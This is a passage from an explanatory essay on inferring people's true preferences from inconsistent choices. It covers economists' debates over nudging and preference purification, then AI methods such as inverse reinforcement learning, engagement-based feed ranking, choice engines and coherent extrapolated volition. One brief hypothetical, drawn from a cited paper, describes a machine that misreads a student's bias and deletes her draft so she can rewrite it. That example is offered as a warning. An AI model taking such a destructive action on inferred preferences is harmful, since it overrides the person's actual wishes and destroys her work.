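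One person's purchases can raise prices for others, so Sugden also defines opportunity for groups. An economy satisfies this version of the criterion if every set of trades that any group of people could make among themselves is either already open to them or would leave at least one member with something clearly worse than she could get anyway. Every competitive market in equilibrium satisfies it. If two separate economies begin to trade, opportunity in this sense increases, even though price changes may leave some individuals with fewer options.

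An economist who adopts the criterion gives up any measure of how well people's lives are going. Sunstein objects that welfare is what matters most, and that voluntary exchange can't justify itself. Sugden replies that Sunstein judges other people's lives from outside, while Sugden himself advises people about their own interests.

But people's view of their own interests may also depend on context. Sugden discusses a small German town, an example he adapts from his critics Malte Dold and Mario Rizzo. He finds it entirely credible that the residents might want to protect the town's traditional shops when they vote, and then use a new hypermarket when they shop. He says he is addressing people as shoppers, and that neither set of preferences has more authority. Choosing rules for everyone, though, seems closer to voting than to shopping. If a resident would accept the opportunity criterion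 in one role and reject it in the other, Sugden has much the same problem with her as the director has with Joe, who takes whichever dish is in front.

The smell of baking doesn't change what anyone can buy, so by this criterion the customers have lost nothing. *The opportunity criterion* models an economy in which traders compete to profit from consumers who don't choose rationally, and the outcome still satisfies the criterion.

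Sugden leaves room for protective rules that people would agree to. Most people would admit that they don't read all the small print when they renew their insurance, so they might welcome a regulator that makes insurers display the most important clauses prominently. Customers who admitted that smells sway them could ask for a ban on artificial ones. But people must first accept that they are prone to the error. Sunstein defends fuel-economy standards by arguing that car buyers give too little attention to running costs, and Sugden answers that a contractarian can't use this argument unless the buyers believe it of themselves. This makes the protection weakest against the most skilful manipulators, because their customers are the least likely to notice the manipulation.

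### Customers who want fewer options

Some customers might prefer a counter without cake. Christian Schubert, in *Opportunity and preference learning* (2015), objects that Sugden's ideal of a "responsible person" leaves out people who deal with uncertainty about their future preferences by constraining themselves. Schubert thinks such people are common. They may want to keep a coherent sense of who they are, avoid being overwhelmed by options, or guard against strong but passing emotions.

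The responsible person regards whatever she will want in the future as her own preference, even if she can't predict it or wouldn't like it now. Schubert takes this as an unconditional endorsement of her future preferences. In his reply, also titled *Opportunity and preference learning*, Sugden says that she is only leaving later decisions to her later self. That later self may act on impulse, but she may also think hard about her reasons or have cultivated better tastes.

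Sugden thinks the important question is whether public policy should hold people to their earlier wishes. A customer might pay a cafeteria to refuse to sell her cake for a month. If she changes her mind after a week, another seller will serve her. Competitive markets tend to supply both such constraints and ways to escape them, so her plan may work only if the law forbids others to sell her cake.

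Sugden also disputes the evidence that large numbers of options overwhelm people. Schubert had cited an experiment in which a supermarket tasting booth offered either six or 24 jams, and shoppers were less likely to buy when there were 24. Sugden answers that later research has not replicated the result, and that the result is hard to reconcile with the success of Walmart and Amazon.

Schubert would judge institutions by whether they let people try out and learn new preferences. In reply, Sugden asks readers to choose between doing their weekly shopping at a well-stocked supermarket and at a small shop that sells only things they have never tried. Hardly anyone would choose the small shop, so the opportunity to learn new preferences can't replace ordinary opportunity as a standard. This is a good reply to Schubert, but it doesn't address the case of the customer who wants the cafeteria to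 refuse to serve her cake.

Sugden concedes that some people would choose to have others enforce limits on them, for instance to resist addictive products, and that his criterion may need amending for such cases. He maintains that these cases are exceptional, and that critics neglect the much larger number of people who choose inconsistently and don't want to be constrained. In a later response to critics, he admits that his scepticism about how often people acknowledge self-control problems was perhaps too casual. The survey by Gold and colleagues, whose respondents mostly accepted nudges on their own diet and exercise, also suggests that the exceptions could be fairly numerous. Sugden's formal analysis gives no value to an opportunity to restrict one's future options, and this would be hard to defend to someone willing to pay for such an opportunity.

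*Taking psychology seriously* argues that people need certain capabilities, as well as opportunity, to feel in control of what they do. In reply to a similar point from Dold and Rizzo, Sugden compares a sense of control to health, which people can pursue for themselves by choosing among their options. His answer works for someone deciding between a dull job and an interesting one, but it is less convincing for someone who knows which option would give her more control and can't bring herself to take it, a possibility Sugden acknowledges.

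### A consistent model without a hidden truth

Infante and colleagues suggest a smaller change, which they call regularisation, for economists who want to keep most of their usual methods. An economist could still fit a consistent set of preferences to someone's inconsistent choices, but treat the result as a useful simplification rather than as what the person truly wants.

Economists already use more or less arbitrary rules to fit other untidy data into their models. A model of where unemployment occurs, for example, may require each job seeker to have exactly one home, though some have two and others have none. An economist using the model might assign each person to the place where they slept most often last month. She wouldn't claim that someone with two homes had one true home all along and had failed to recognise it.

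Infante and colleagues suspect that economists came to believe in latent preferences because of the way they build models. Behavioural economists often start with the standard theory of choice and add a variable for some psychological influence, such as the way people distort probabilities. This is a sensible way to improve predictions. But because economists usually think of the standard theory as a theory of rational choice, they are tempted to remove the influence from the model and call what remains the person's true preferences. An economist who regularises can do the same calculation without claiming that the result is what the person truly prefers.

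The director could adopt the rule that Joe prefers whichever dish he has bought more often, or whichever he orders from a printed menu. Either rule gives Joe consistent preferences that she can plan around. The choice of rule hardly matters if she only wants to forecast how many people will come to lunch, but it may determine where she puts the cake.

The doctor has the same difficulty, because the patient's survey answers count against the operation when taken at face value and in favour of it after the correction based on prospect theory. Calling either reading a convention is more honest than calling it her true preference, but the doctor's choice of convention may determine whether she lives or dies.

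Economists who regularise give up the claim that they are correcting errors or helping people choose better, which Infante and colleagues describe as a significant retreat. They also lose their grounds for objecting when the smell of baking leads customers to buy more cake. If they infer preferences from what people buy most often, they will soon conclude that the customers prefer cake. An economist could exclude those sales, but she would need a reason from outside this rule.

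### Comparing one's own points of view

In *The view from Manywhere*, Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2023) refuse, like Sugden, to say which dish a customer ought to choose. But they think people may have reason to object to some of the influences on them. They imagine a man at a restaurant who would enjoy a large dessert but would then feel sleepy all afternoon. Sugden would leave the decision to the man as he is at the table, while a defender of purification would ask what an error-free version of him would do.

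Lecouteux and Mitrouchev want the man himself to compare the points of view he takes in different situations. He can complain in the afternoon that the dessert has ruined his work, and he can complain just as fairly at the table that skipping it would ruin his meal. If he considers both complaints before ordering and takes responsibility for the decision, he has no legitimate complaint against himself later, whatever he chooses.

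Lecouteux and Mitrouchev also give a formal test, which they call the self-determination criterion. Let *M* be the set of features that influence a person's choice, and *K* the set of features he is aware of. Then *M* \ *K* contains the influences he doesn't know about. His situation is better than an alternative, with sets *M*′ and *K*′, if

*M* \ *K* ⊂ *M*′ \ *K*′,

which means that every influence hidden from him in his situation would also be hidden in the alternative, and the alternative has at least one more.

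In their example, a medium-sized, sugar-free cake stands on a blue plate in front of the other desserts. The man has noticed the plate and the cake's size. The cake's size and position influence him, so its position is the only hidden influence. If someone tells him that people tend to take whatever is in front, he no longer has any hidden influences and his situation has improved, whether or not he takes the cake. He may even decide to keep relying on its position as a quick way to make a difficult choice.

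The cafeteria director may therefore use either display if she tells her customers how displays affect people. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev favour this kind of education over nudges. They give up any claim about which outcomes are better, and so accept, though many doctors would dislike it, that eating badly while knowing why and being happy with the reasons is preferable to eating well only because of pressures one doesn't recognise, such as the shaming of fat people.

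Under the criterion, customers can clearly object to the smell of baking as long as they don't know that it affects them. But the director could meet the objection by putting up a notice, even if customers went on buying just as much cake because of the smell. Some customers might read the notice, resent the smell and still give in to it.

The formal test also leaves out facts people would want to know. The man in the restaurant hasn't noticed that the cake is sugar-free, although he would care if he knew. Because this fact doesn't yet influence him, it isn't in *M*, and telling him wouldn't reduce the number of hidden influences. A restaurant that didn't disclose its cakes' ingredients could do as well on the test as one that listed them all.

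The test can't rank every pair of policies either. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev give the example of choosing between two campaigns against obesity, one about how addictive added sugar is and the other about the effects of marketing. Each would reveal an influence that the other left hidden. They suggest starting with the influences that change behaviour most, which would also avoid giving people too much information.

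A more basic difficulty is that the man must compare his points of view in some particular place and mood. He might give more weight to his enjoyment of the meal at the table, and more to his work when he is sleepy in the afternoon. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev can accept this, because they ask only that he consider more than one perspective and don't promise that he will reach the correct answer. An economist therefore can't treat his conclusion as his true preference.

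### A broader idea of rationality

Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman deny that anything is wrong with Joe. Fumagalli (2025), in *Standard rationality versus inclusive rationality*, sets out and criticises their theory of inclusive rationality. Rizzo and Whitman think that rational preferences may be "inchoate, incomplete, inconsistent, mutable, and dependent on context". People may form their preferences as they choose, and making all of them consistent can take more effort than it is worth. Rizzo and Whitman judge behaviour by how well people achieve their own goals in their actual environment.

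They point out that people may follow a default because it saves them the effort of deciding, or because they take it as a recommendation from a source they trust. Joe could take the dish in front for either reason. If he does, the director can't justify moving the fruit forward by saying that Joe's choices are inconsistent.

Fumagalli replies that the standard theory of rationality can accommodate much of this. Suppose someone prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to cake, and cake to an apple. An economist could treat "an apple when the alternative is a banana" and "an apple when the alternative is cake" as different options. If the economist describes the other foods the same way, the three preferences involve six different options and no longer form a circle.

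Rizzo and Whitman object that if economists may redescribe the options whenever a choice looks inconsistent, the theory rules nothing out. Fumagalli answers that some descriptions are more plausible than others, and that economists can often check whether a feature affects a person's preferences. But Joe would pay a little extra for whatever is in front, so position seems to pass this check. His choices would then be consistent, and the director would again have no error to correct.

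Fumagalli's more serious criticism is that Rizzo and Whitman don't make clear what would count as irrational. They accept that clear mistakes are possible in principle, and suggest that some behaviour of children, addicts and people with mental illness might qualify. They also say outsiders usually lack the evidence to identify mistakes. Fumagalli concludes that their theory is hard to test and that governments can't use it to work out which policies make people better off. To use it that way, an economist would need to know what people's goals are, how to measure their success, and whether achieving every goal is good for them.

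These are fair objections to inclusive rationality as a measure of welfare. They do less to weaken it as an argument against paternalism, and Fumagalli agrees with many of Rizzo and Whitman's criticisms of paternalist policies.

Rizzo and Whitman give up the idea that economists can detect mistakes by looking for inconsistent choices. But their emphasis on people's own goals suggests an objection to the director's use of the smell of baking. Following a good smell is a sensible rule of thumb if it usually leads to fresh food. The director uses the smell to sell frozen cakes to people who want fresh ones, so these customers don't get what they want. This objection doesn't assume that customers have a hidden preference for fruit, but it wouldn't apply to those who don't care whether the cake is fresh.

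### The economist's own values

An economist who calls the position of the cake part of the "context" has already made a value judgement, because she assumes it shouldn't matter to the customer. In *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, Lecouteux and Mitrouchev argue that economists should state such values openly. They imagine a voter who supports a politician, Smith, whose team has artificially increased his visibility on social media. An economist may think this should matter to the voter because it shows that Smith can't be trusted, but the voter may regard it as an acceptable way to campaign.

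Lecouteux and Mitrouchev also discuss a measure of happiness that Kahneman once proposed, which adds up how good or bad each moment feels. Using that measure, the director would put in front whichever dish customers enjoyed most while eating. Suppose, though, that a customer enjoys cake more while she eats it but looks back more fondly on her lunches with fruit. Somebody has to decide whether the experience or the memory matters more, and Kahneman later gave more weight to what people remember.

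Lecouteux and Mitrouchev prefer to start from people's choices and ask when those choices deserve to count. They propose a weaker version of consumer sovereignty called consumer autonomy, under which a person's choice settles what is better for her only if she knows about all the irrelevant influences on it and accepts them. A customer who knows that a smell is tempting her, and wishes it weren't, has not chosen autonomously.

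By this standard, a notice about the smell would not be enough to clear the director of blame. She also couldn't cite her cake sales as proof that customers were better off, because some of them didn't know about the smell and others knew but didn't accept it. She would still not know which dish to put in front, since discounting the cake sales doesn't show that anyone would have been better off with fruit.

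The economist must also decide which influences are irrelevant before she can say what customers need to know, and her own values affect that decision. If she says openly that she considers artificial smells irrelevant, customers who enjoy them can disagree. They would find it much harder to argue with a claim about preferences they supposedly have without knowing it.

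## Can a machine separate people's preferences from their errors?

A cafeteria customer might find it even harder to dispute a claim about her hidden preferences if it came from a computer with a record of every lunch she had bought. Computer scientists want such a program because a machine can't serve people well unless its designers have some way to tell it what those people want. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program takes a record of someone's behaviour and works out which goals would explain it. The machine can then pursue those goals for the person, even in situations the record doesn't cover. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000, and engineers have since used the technique to guide self-driving cars, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts.

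These programs usually model people as choosing the best available action, apart from random slips. This describes a good driver fairly well. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of a person who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. The assumption works badly here because the lapses all go in the same direction, so a program that allows only for random slips will infer that this person wants to smoke.

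### One behaviour, many goals

A program that allows for systematic errors has to work out both what a person wants and how they go about getting it. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that behaviour alone can't separate the two.

Armstrong and Mindermann represent a person's goals with a reward function, *R*, which scores every action in every situation. A planner, *p*, turns the reward function into a policy, π, which specifies what the person does in each situation. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and blind spots. A planner and a reward function fit the person if *p*(*R*) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine already has the whole policy, so observing the person further would add no information.

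Consider Joe, who takes cake or fruit, whichever is in front. All of the following pairs fit him perfectly.

| What Joe wants (reward function) | How Joe chooses (planner) |
|---|---|
| Fruit scores 1, cake 0 | Takes the best dish he notices, but notices only the one in front |
| Cake scores 1, fruit 0 | Takes the best dish he notices, but notices only the one in front |
| The dish in front scores 1, the other 0 | Takes the dish with the highest score |
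| The dish in front scores −1, the other 0 | Takes the dish with the lowest score |
| Every dish scores 0 | Takes the dish in front, whatever the scores |

If the first row is true, the director helps Joe by moving the fruit forward. If the second is true, she should move the cake forward, and if the third is true, either display suits him. In the fourth row, Joe is perfectly anti-rational. He wants the dish at the back but always takes the one at the front, so a helpful machine would replace the dish he took with the other one.

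Every explanation has an opposite of this kind. For any planner *p*, let −*p* be the planner that treats each reward function *R* as *p* would treat −*R*. Then (−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*), because the two minus signs cancel. When Joe takes the cake on Monday, he may want it and be good at getting what he wants, or he may want to avoid it and be equally bad at avoiding it.

Asking Joe wouldn't settle the matter either, because his answer is also behaviour, and a machine can learn from it only by assuming something about how his answers relate to what he wants.

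### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Scientists often have several explanations that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that describes them both.

1. Anyone who has a pair that fits Joe can calculate his policy by applying the planner to the reward function. This takes very little extra code, so describing the policy can't take much more code than describing the simplest pair.
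2. Given the policy, a few more lines of code are enough to write down any of the last three rows of the table. The third row, for example, gives a score of 1 to whatever the policy says Joe will do.
3. Those three rows are therefore among the simplest explanations of Joe's behaviour, and they would be for anyone else's.
4. Turning any pair into its opposite takes only two minus signs, so the true pair and its opposite are about equally simple.

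The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since somebody could invent one in which the true pair was a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is more complicated than the rows in step 3, because it would have to include the exact size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. Even if the conjecture is false, step 4 means that we can't use simplicity to distinguish a goal from its opposite.

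Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a machine needs assumptions it can't get from observation, about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions. People must share some of them, because they often agree about when someone is being irrational. A weak one, that people tend to do more or less what they want, is enough to reject the anti-rational Joe, but it doesn't help the director choose among the first three rows of the table.

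Infante and colleagues similarly complained that economists can't identify people's errors without assuming what those people really prefer. But Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that Joe has a true reward function and ask whether a machine could find it, while Infante and colleagues doubt that he has one. If they are right, even a machine with excellent assumptions about human error could fail to rank cake and fruit for Joe, because he has no ranking to find.

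An observer may have more to go on than behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong hand at poker and decides to call Bob's bet. She may want his money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and think from his confident manner that his hand is better. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, but someone who could read the procedure in her head might see whether she was relying on the cards or on Bob's manner, and whether she called because she expected to win or to lose. This resembles the economists' idea of using an eye test or a brain scan to show that a person misread the options. Reading the procedure would help only if the observer knew what its parts meant, and nobody can yet read a brain that way.

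### Building in the biases

Before this result, researchers had begun to build models of particular biases into programs, much as Bleichrodt and colleagues use prospect theory to correct a patient's answers. Evans and colleagues modelled false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, in which people give far less weight to a reward as soon as it involves any delay. In a simple version, a reward *d* days away counts for 1/(1 + *d*) of its full value. A person who discounts this way prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which counts as only $55. But she prefers $110 in 31 days, which counts as $3.44, to $100 in 30 days, which counts as $3.23. When the 30th day comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

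Their program received data on three trips by an imaginary person through a small town. She ate at a doughnut shop on two of them, and on the other she went to a vegetarian café by a long route that bypassed a doughnut shop. A program that doesn't model the bias infers that she prefers doughnuts and that the café trip was a random slip. The program that models the bias can explain the detour as avoiding temptation, and it gave a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54 percent thought she preferred the café.

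Neither figure is far from 50%, and the program's answer shifts further towards the café if its designers assume that random slips are rare. The designers also decided in advance that her true preference is the one without the discounting. For someone who wishes she ate fewer doughnuts, this matches the self-control reading of "as judged by themselves". But another designer could suppose that she loves doughnuts and sometimes has an exaggerated fear of them, and the detour would fit that assumption too.

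A wrong model of bias can do harm. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, imagine a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. A machine that attributed her lateness to a weakness for short-term pleasures might infer that she enjoys writing through the night, and delete her draft so that she could write it again.

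Shah and colleagues tried to have a neural network learn the planner from data. They simulated 12 kinds of people moving around a grid of rewards and penalties, so they knew the true goals. They measured how much of the possible reward a machine would get by pursuing the goals it inferred. The table gives their results for one simulated person, who gives in to temptation without foreseeing that they will.

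| Assumption about how the person plans | Share of possible reward obtained | Moves predicted correctly on new grids |
|---|---|---|
| Plans perfectly | 86% | 60% |
| Usually picks good moves, with random slips | 74% | 59% |
| Plans as on other tasks where the goals are known | 91% | 59% |
| Plans almost perfectly, as a starting point for learning | 88% | 62% |
| None | 3% | 71% |

The program predicted the moves best when it had no built-in assumption about the person's competence, but it then learned almost nothing about the goals, as Armstrong and Mindermann's result would suggest. Accurate prediction is therefore not proof that a machine has identified what somebody wants.

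Strong assumptions were also risky. Assuming perfect planning yielded 87 percent of the possible reward when the assumption was true, but under 9 percent when the simulated person had the same goals and made random slips. Averaged over all 12 simulated people, the two methods that learned the planner did better than either fixed assumption. However, the neural network planned imperfectly. For the person who planned perfectly, it obtained about 87 percent of the reward, while an exact planning procedure obtained 98 percent. Much stronger networks now exist, so that loss may matter less today, but they would still need an assumption because the behaviour doesn't contain the missing information.

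### Better predictions since 2025

Recent papers refine the models but do not avoid this difficulty. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) estimates people's biases by modelling what they attend to, which might help a director learn whether customers overlook the fruit. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the usual assumption that a person's way of choosing stays fixed. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) offers a simpler way to calculate a reward function, and notes that if the assumed model of behaviour is wrong, the calculated function "need not equal" the person's actual one.

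*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) has the advantage of studying language models that the researchers intended to have particular preferences. Estimating preferences and decision errors together generally predicted new choices better than assuming that the models acted perfectly on the intended preferences. It also predicted them better than estimating preferences alone. This is good evidence that modeling errors improves prediction, but Shah and colleagues' last row shows why better prediction can't confirm that the estimated preferences are the true ones.

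People can find it difficult to predict even their own ordinary choices. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) found that people say they want an AI to draft their emails when the matter is urgent, but that their choices depend more on how much effort the email takes. Programs trained on those choices predicted them with just under 60 percent accuracy. The word "mispredict" in the title implies that the choices are correct and the people's own account is mistaken. That is reasonable if the aim is to predict their choices, but someone who wants to keep writing her own difficult emails might say that her account was right and her choices were lazy.

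Predicting what someone would want on reflection is harder to score, because the person has to reflect before anyone can check the prediction. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) has a language model guide users through a dialogue about their values and uses what they say to direct an AI system. The paper holds that people's preferences in new contexts are rarely "pre-defined artifacts waiting to be extracted" and instead form through reflection, a view Sugden could accept. But if the dialogue helps form a preference, different questions might have formed a different one. A high accuracy score would then show only that the machine could predict what people prefer after the dialogue it led.

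*From Weights to Words* (2026) describes a useful safeguard in which a program shows a person a plain-language statement of what it has inferred about them, which they can edit. A customer could at least delete a line saying that she really wants fruit. In experiments with about 450 people judging moral dilemmas and a similar number choosing films, the researchers tested separately whether the edits improved the program's predictions and whether people endorsed the results.

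Language models may also have learned many shared assumptions about error, since people often write about one another's mistakes. Such a model could probably infer that the late student didn't want to miss her deadline. It would be less useful where people disagree, as they do about the Allais gambles. Armstrong and Mindermann cite that disagreement as a reason to think that any division of behaviour into goals and errors partly reflects the background of whoever makes it.

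### What a long session means

Social media companies already infer users' preferences from behaviour on an enormous scale, mostly from engagement such as clicks, replies and viewing time. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare such a company to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may be hoping someone will take the bowl away.

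In their model, a user has an impulsive system 1 and a forward-looking system 2. Each item on the platform is worth *v* on average to system 2, and using the time elsewhere would be worth *W*. After each item, system 2 still wants more with probability *q*. Once it has had enough, system 1 keeps the user scrolling with probability *p* after each item, which the authors call the content's moreishness. If the user visits at all, the expected session length, *T*, and the expected benefit to system 2, *S*, are

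*T* = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

*S* = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

Suppose *v* is 2 and *W* is 1, so each item the user wants brings a net gain of 1 and each unwanted item brings a loss of 1. The company then tries two changes to its content.

| | Items wanted | Unwanted items | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original content (*q* = 0.8, *p* = 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
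| Content that stays interesting for longer (*q* = 8/9, *p* = 0) | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| More moreish content (*q* = 0.8, *p* = 0.8) | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |

Both changes lengthen the average session from five items to nine, so a company that looks only at session length can't tell them apart. If the company makes the content still more moreish, sessions lengthen until *p* reaches 5/6, where the user gains nothing by visiting. Beyond that point she quits altogether. This happens even though the company in the model is trying to make its users happy.

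Kleinberg and colleagues suggest ways to tell the two cases apart. A company could ask users how long they had meant to stay, check whether sessions are getting longer while fewer people visit, or insert a break and see who leaves. They acknowledge that conclusions from design changes such as the break depend on the designer's intuitions about how a change affects users and "cannot be inferred from data alone".

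The model assumes the self-control reading, since system 2 would rather stop but anticipates that system 1 will keep the user scrolling. The authors simply take system 2's preferences to be the "actual" ones. That assumption fits someone who deletes an app in disgust, but it less obviously fits someone who likes to waste an evening now and then.

### Asking users what they want to see

For their 2025 paper *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each user and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed, then asked the user whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

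Overall, the users slightly preferred the ranked tweets to the latest ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the latest ones. These tweets were also much angrier. So engagement was a tolerable guide to what these users said they wanted in general, but a poor one for political tweets.

Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each user's set of about 20 tweets by that user's own answers. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the user's opponents stayed about the same. With so few tweets to choose from, the new feed couldn't include many civil ones from the other side. Still, the result suggests that some people want a one-sided feed even when they stop to think about it.

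This approach accepts what users say they want, so it is closer to the self-control reading than to the error-free one. It doesn't quite match either reading, because nobody asked the users whether they had clicked against their better judgement. A designer who used the error-free reading might call the wish for a one-sided feed a bias and correct it, and the users could fairly object that this was not what they had said.

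In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared feeds on X (formerly Twitter) with users' general values, such as caring for others or respecting tradition. Among 715 American users, the correlation between a person's stated values and those in posts from accounts they followed averaged 0.30, while the correlation with the values that the ranking promoted was −0.15. The negative correlation doesn't prove that people disliked their feeds, because someone can hold a value without wanting to read about it.

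The study also suggests that platforms can misread replies. The posts that people liked and reposted tended to fit their values, but the posts they replied to fitted much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. X has reportedly given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If people often reply to disagree, the ranking treats their objections as signs that they want more such posts. Epstein and colleagues haven't tested this explanation causally, and they had few replies to study. But a user who argues with a post she detests may be acting on her values without any error, and the company's model of her would then be wrong.

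### Choice engines

In *Choice engines and paternalistic AI*, Sunstein (2024) proposes using AI more directly to address people's errors, through "choice engines" that help consumers who lack information or have behavioural biases. He is especially concerned with internalities, the costs that people impose on their future selves. Because people care about different things, he wants the engines to be highly personalised and to leave a great deal of freedom of choice. He also warns that self-interested companies could use the same technology to exploit the biases it is meant to correct.

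A choice engine could easily help someone find the cheapest energy tariff, and she could check the answer herself. Ted, the reluctant smoker, might welcome one that helped him quit, which would satisfy the self-control reading. But the proposal as a whole relies on the error-free reading, because an engine is supposed to correct biases that people may not know they have. For Jane, who is content with her cake, the engine's designers would have to decide whether her lunch harms her future self or is simply what she wants. Personalisation makes this harder, because they would have to separate preferences from errors for each customer.

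In *Brave New World* (2025), Sunstein adds that the law might authorise or require choice engines, and that these engines might nudge or even oblige consumers to consider the costs they impose on others. That may be good policy, but it goes beyond making people better off as judged by themselves.

Sunstein (2026), in *Liberal AI*, connects the idea to John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek, who defended freedom of choice partly because of what individuals know. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a critical response, argues that the engine would be most dangerous if it worked. It summarizes Sunstein as arguing that AI can know a person's biases, and even what she will want next year, better than she does. She can check a forecast about next year when the time comes, but if the engine has been choosing her lunches in the meantime, it may have helped make the forecast come true, much as the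 default health plan gave Mary the preference that seemed to justify it.

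## What follows for AI meant to serve the people we wish we were?

A choice engine would help one shopper at a time. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) considered a future machine far more intelligent than any human. He proposed that its first task should be to work out what humanity would want under better conditions and then act on the answer.

Yudkowsky starts with the case of Fred, who wants a diamond and must choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for A but his "volition" is for B, because Fred would have asked for B if he had known where the diamond was. Critics of preference purification could agree, as Sugden did about Norma and her boxes of fruit.

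Most questions are harder, so the machine would need a way to extrapolate what someone would want. Yudkowsky imagines it starting from a detailed model of the person's mind. It would add knowledge, let the modelled person spend a year thinking or fifty years growing up, and see what they wanted by then. He would like the machine to set a few background rules that people could learn and understand, unless it found that they wanted something else entirely. He doesn't expect it to make everyday choices for people, such as what to have for lunch. Still, a procedure for finding out what billions of people would want ought to give a sensible result for one person choosing between two snacks, even if the result is that there is no answer.

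### How the proposal compares with nudging

Several of Yudkowsky's conditions resemble the four that Thaler and Sunstein later used to identify a bad decision. He doesn't compare his proposal with nudging, and *Nudge* came out four years after it.

| What people would want if they... | Example or explanation | Nearest part of the nudge standard |
|---|---|---|
| knew more | Fred learns which box holds the diamond | Complete information |
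| thought faster | Someone who planned to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks sees an easier way | Unlimited cognitive abilities |
| were more the people they wished they were | Fred outgrows a hatred that he would reject | Complete self-control |
| had grown up farther together | People's opinions develop through contact with one another | None |
| could decide how to be extrapolated | People choose which of their desires should count | None |

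A later summary, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, is even closer to the nudge standard because it supposes people would have "better self-control".

The first two conditions fit the error-free reading of "as judged by themselves". Bill thinks his high-fat diet is sensible and has never said he wants a different lunch, but he might want one if he knew more. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) describes a similar aim for an AI serving one person, which is to do what that person would want if they were "rational and informed".

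Yudkowsky's example of the third condition goes further than the self-control reading, though the condition sounds similar because it starts from a wish the person already has. Fred has decided to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. A machine that could read Fred's mind would find that he actually hates Steve, but believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky concludes that the killing isn't part of Fred's volition.

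Ted, the reluctant smoker, could tell a friend that he wishes he had never started, but Fred would deny that hatred had anything to do with his decision. Fred does wish to be free of hatred. But the claim that hatred influenced his decision comes from the machine, and it can be true only if Fred is wrong about himself. So even this condition relies partly on the error-free reading.

The last condition in the table has no counterpart in *Nudge* and would resolve one of the critics' complaints. A cafeteria director decides for her customers that the position of the cake shouldn't matter, whereas under Yudkowsky's proposal the customers would decide for themselves which influences to leave out. Their decisions might still depend on when they were asked, such as before or after lunch.

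### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky expects that people's extrapolated wishes will often be unclear, and offers three rough measures of how unclear they are.

- **Spread** is unpredictability. You might have a 30 percent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can calculate.
- **Muddle** is self-contradiction. If you got the banana you wouldn't want it, and if you didn't get it you would complain.
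- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to you as you are now. At a short distance you would readily agree. At a long distance you would find the wish incomprehensible.

Infante and colleagues' version of Joe, who would regret either the cake or the fruit, is muddled in almost exactly this sense.

The machine would act only where people's extrapolated wishes "cohere", which depends on how strong and clear the wishes are as well as how many people share them. A strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of people might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60 percent. Where the extrapolation gives widely varying results, the machine should leave options open and wait for people to decide. It should also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake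 enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

Yudkowsky proposed that if people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the machine should shut down safely or call a programmer instead of guessing. This is much more cautious than attributing a complete set of preferences to an unconscious patient. But he had second thoughts about his rules on agreement within two days of writing them. He worried that requiring compromise would make it too hard to replace a bad first design, and came to see the rules as optional features of a good future that the first version of the machine might not need.

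### One employee, two starting points

In Read and van Leeuwen's study, office workers ordered more junk food when they were hungry. A hypothetical worker, Eva, orders a Mars bar in the late afternoon, when she is hungry, and an apple after lunch, when she is full. A machine models her mind at both times and extrapolates from both models.

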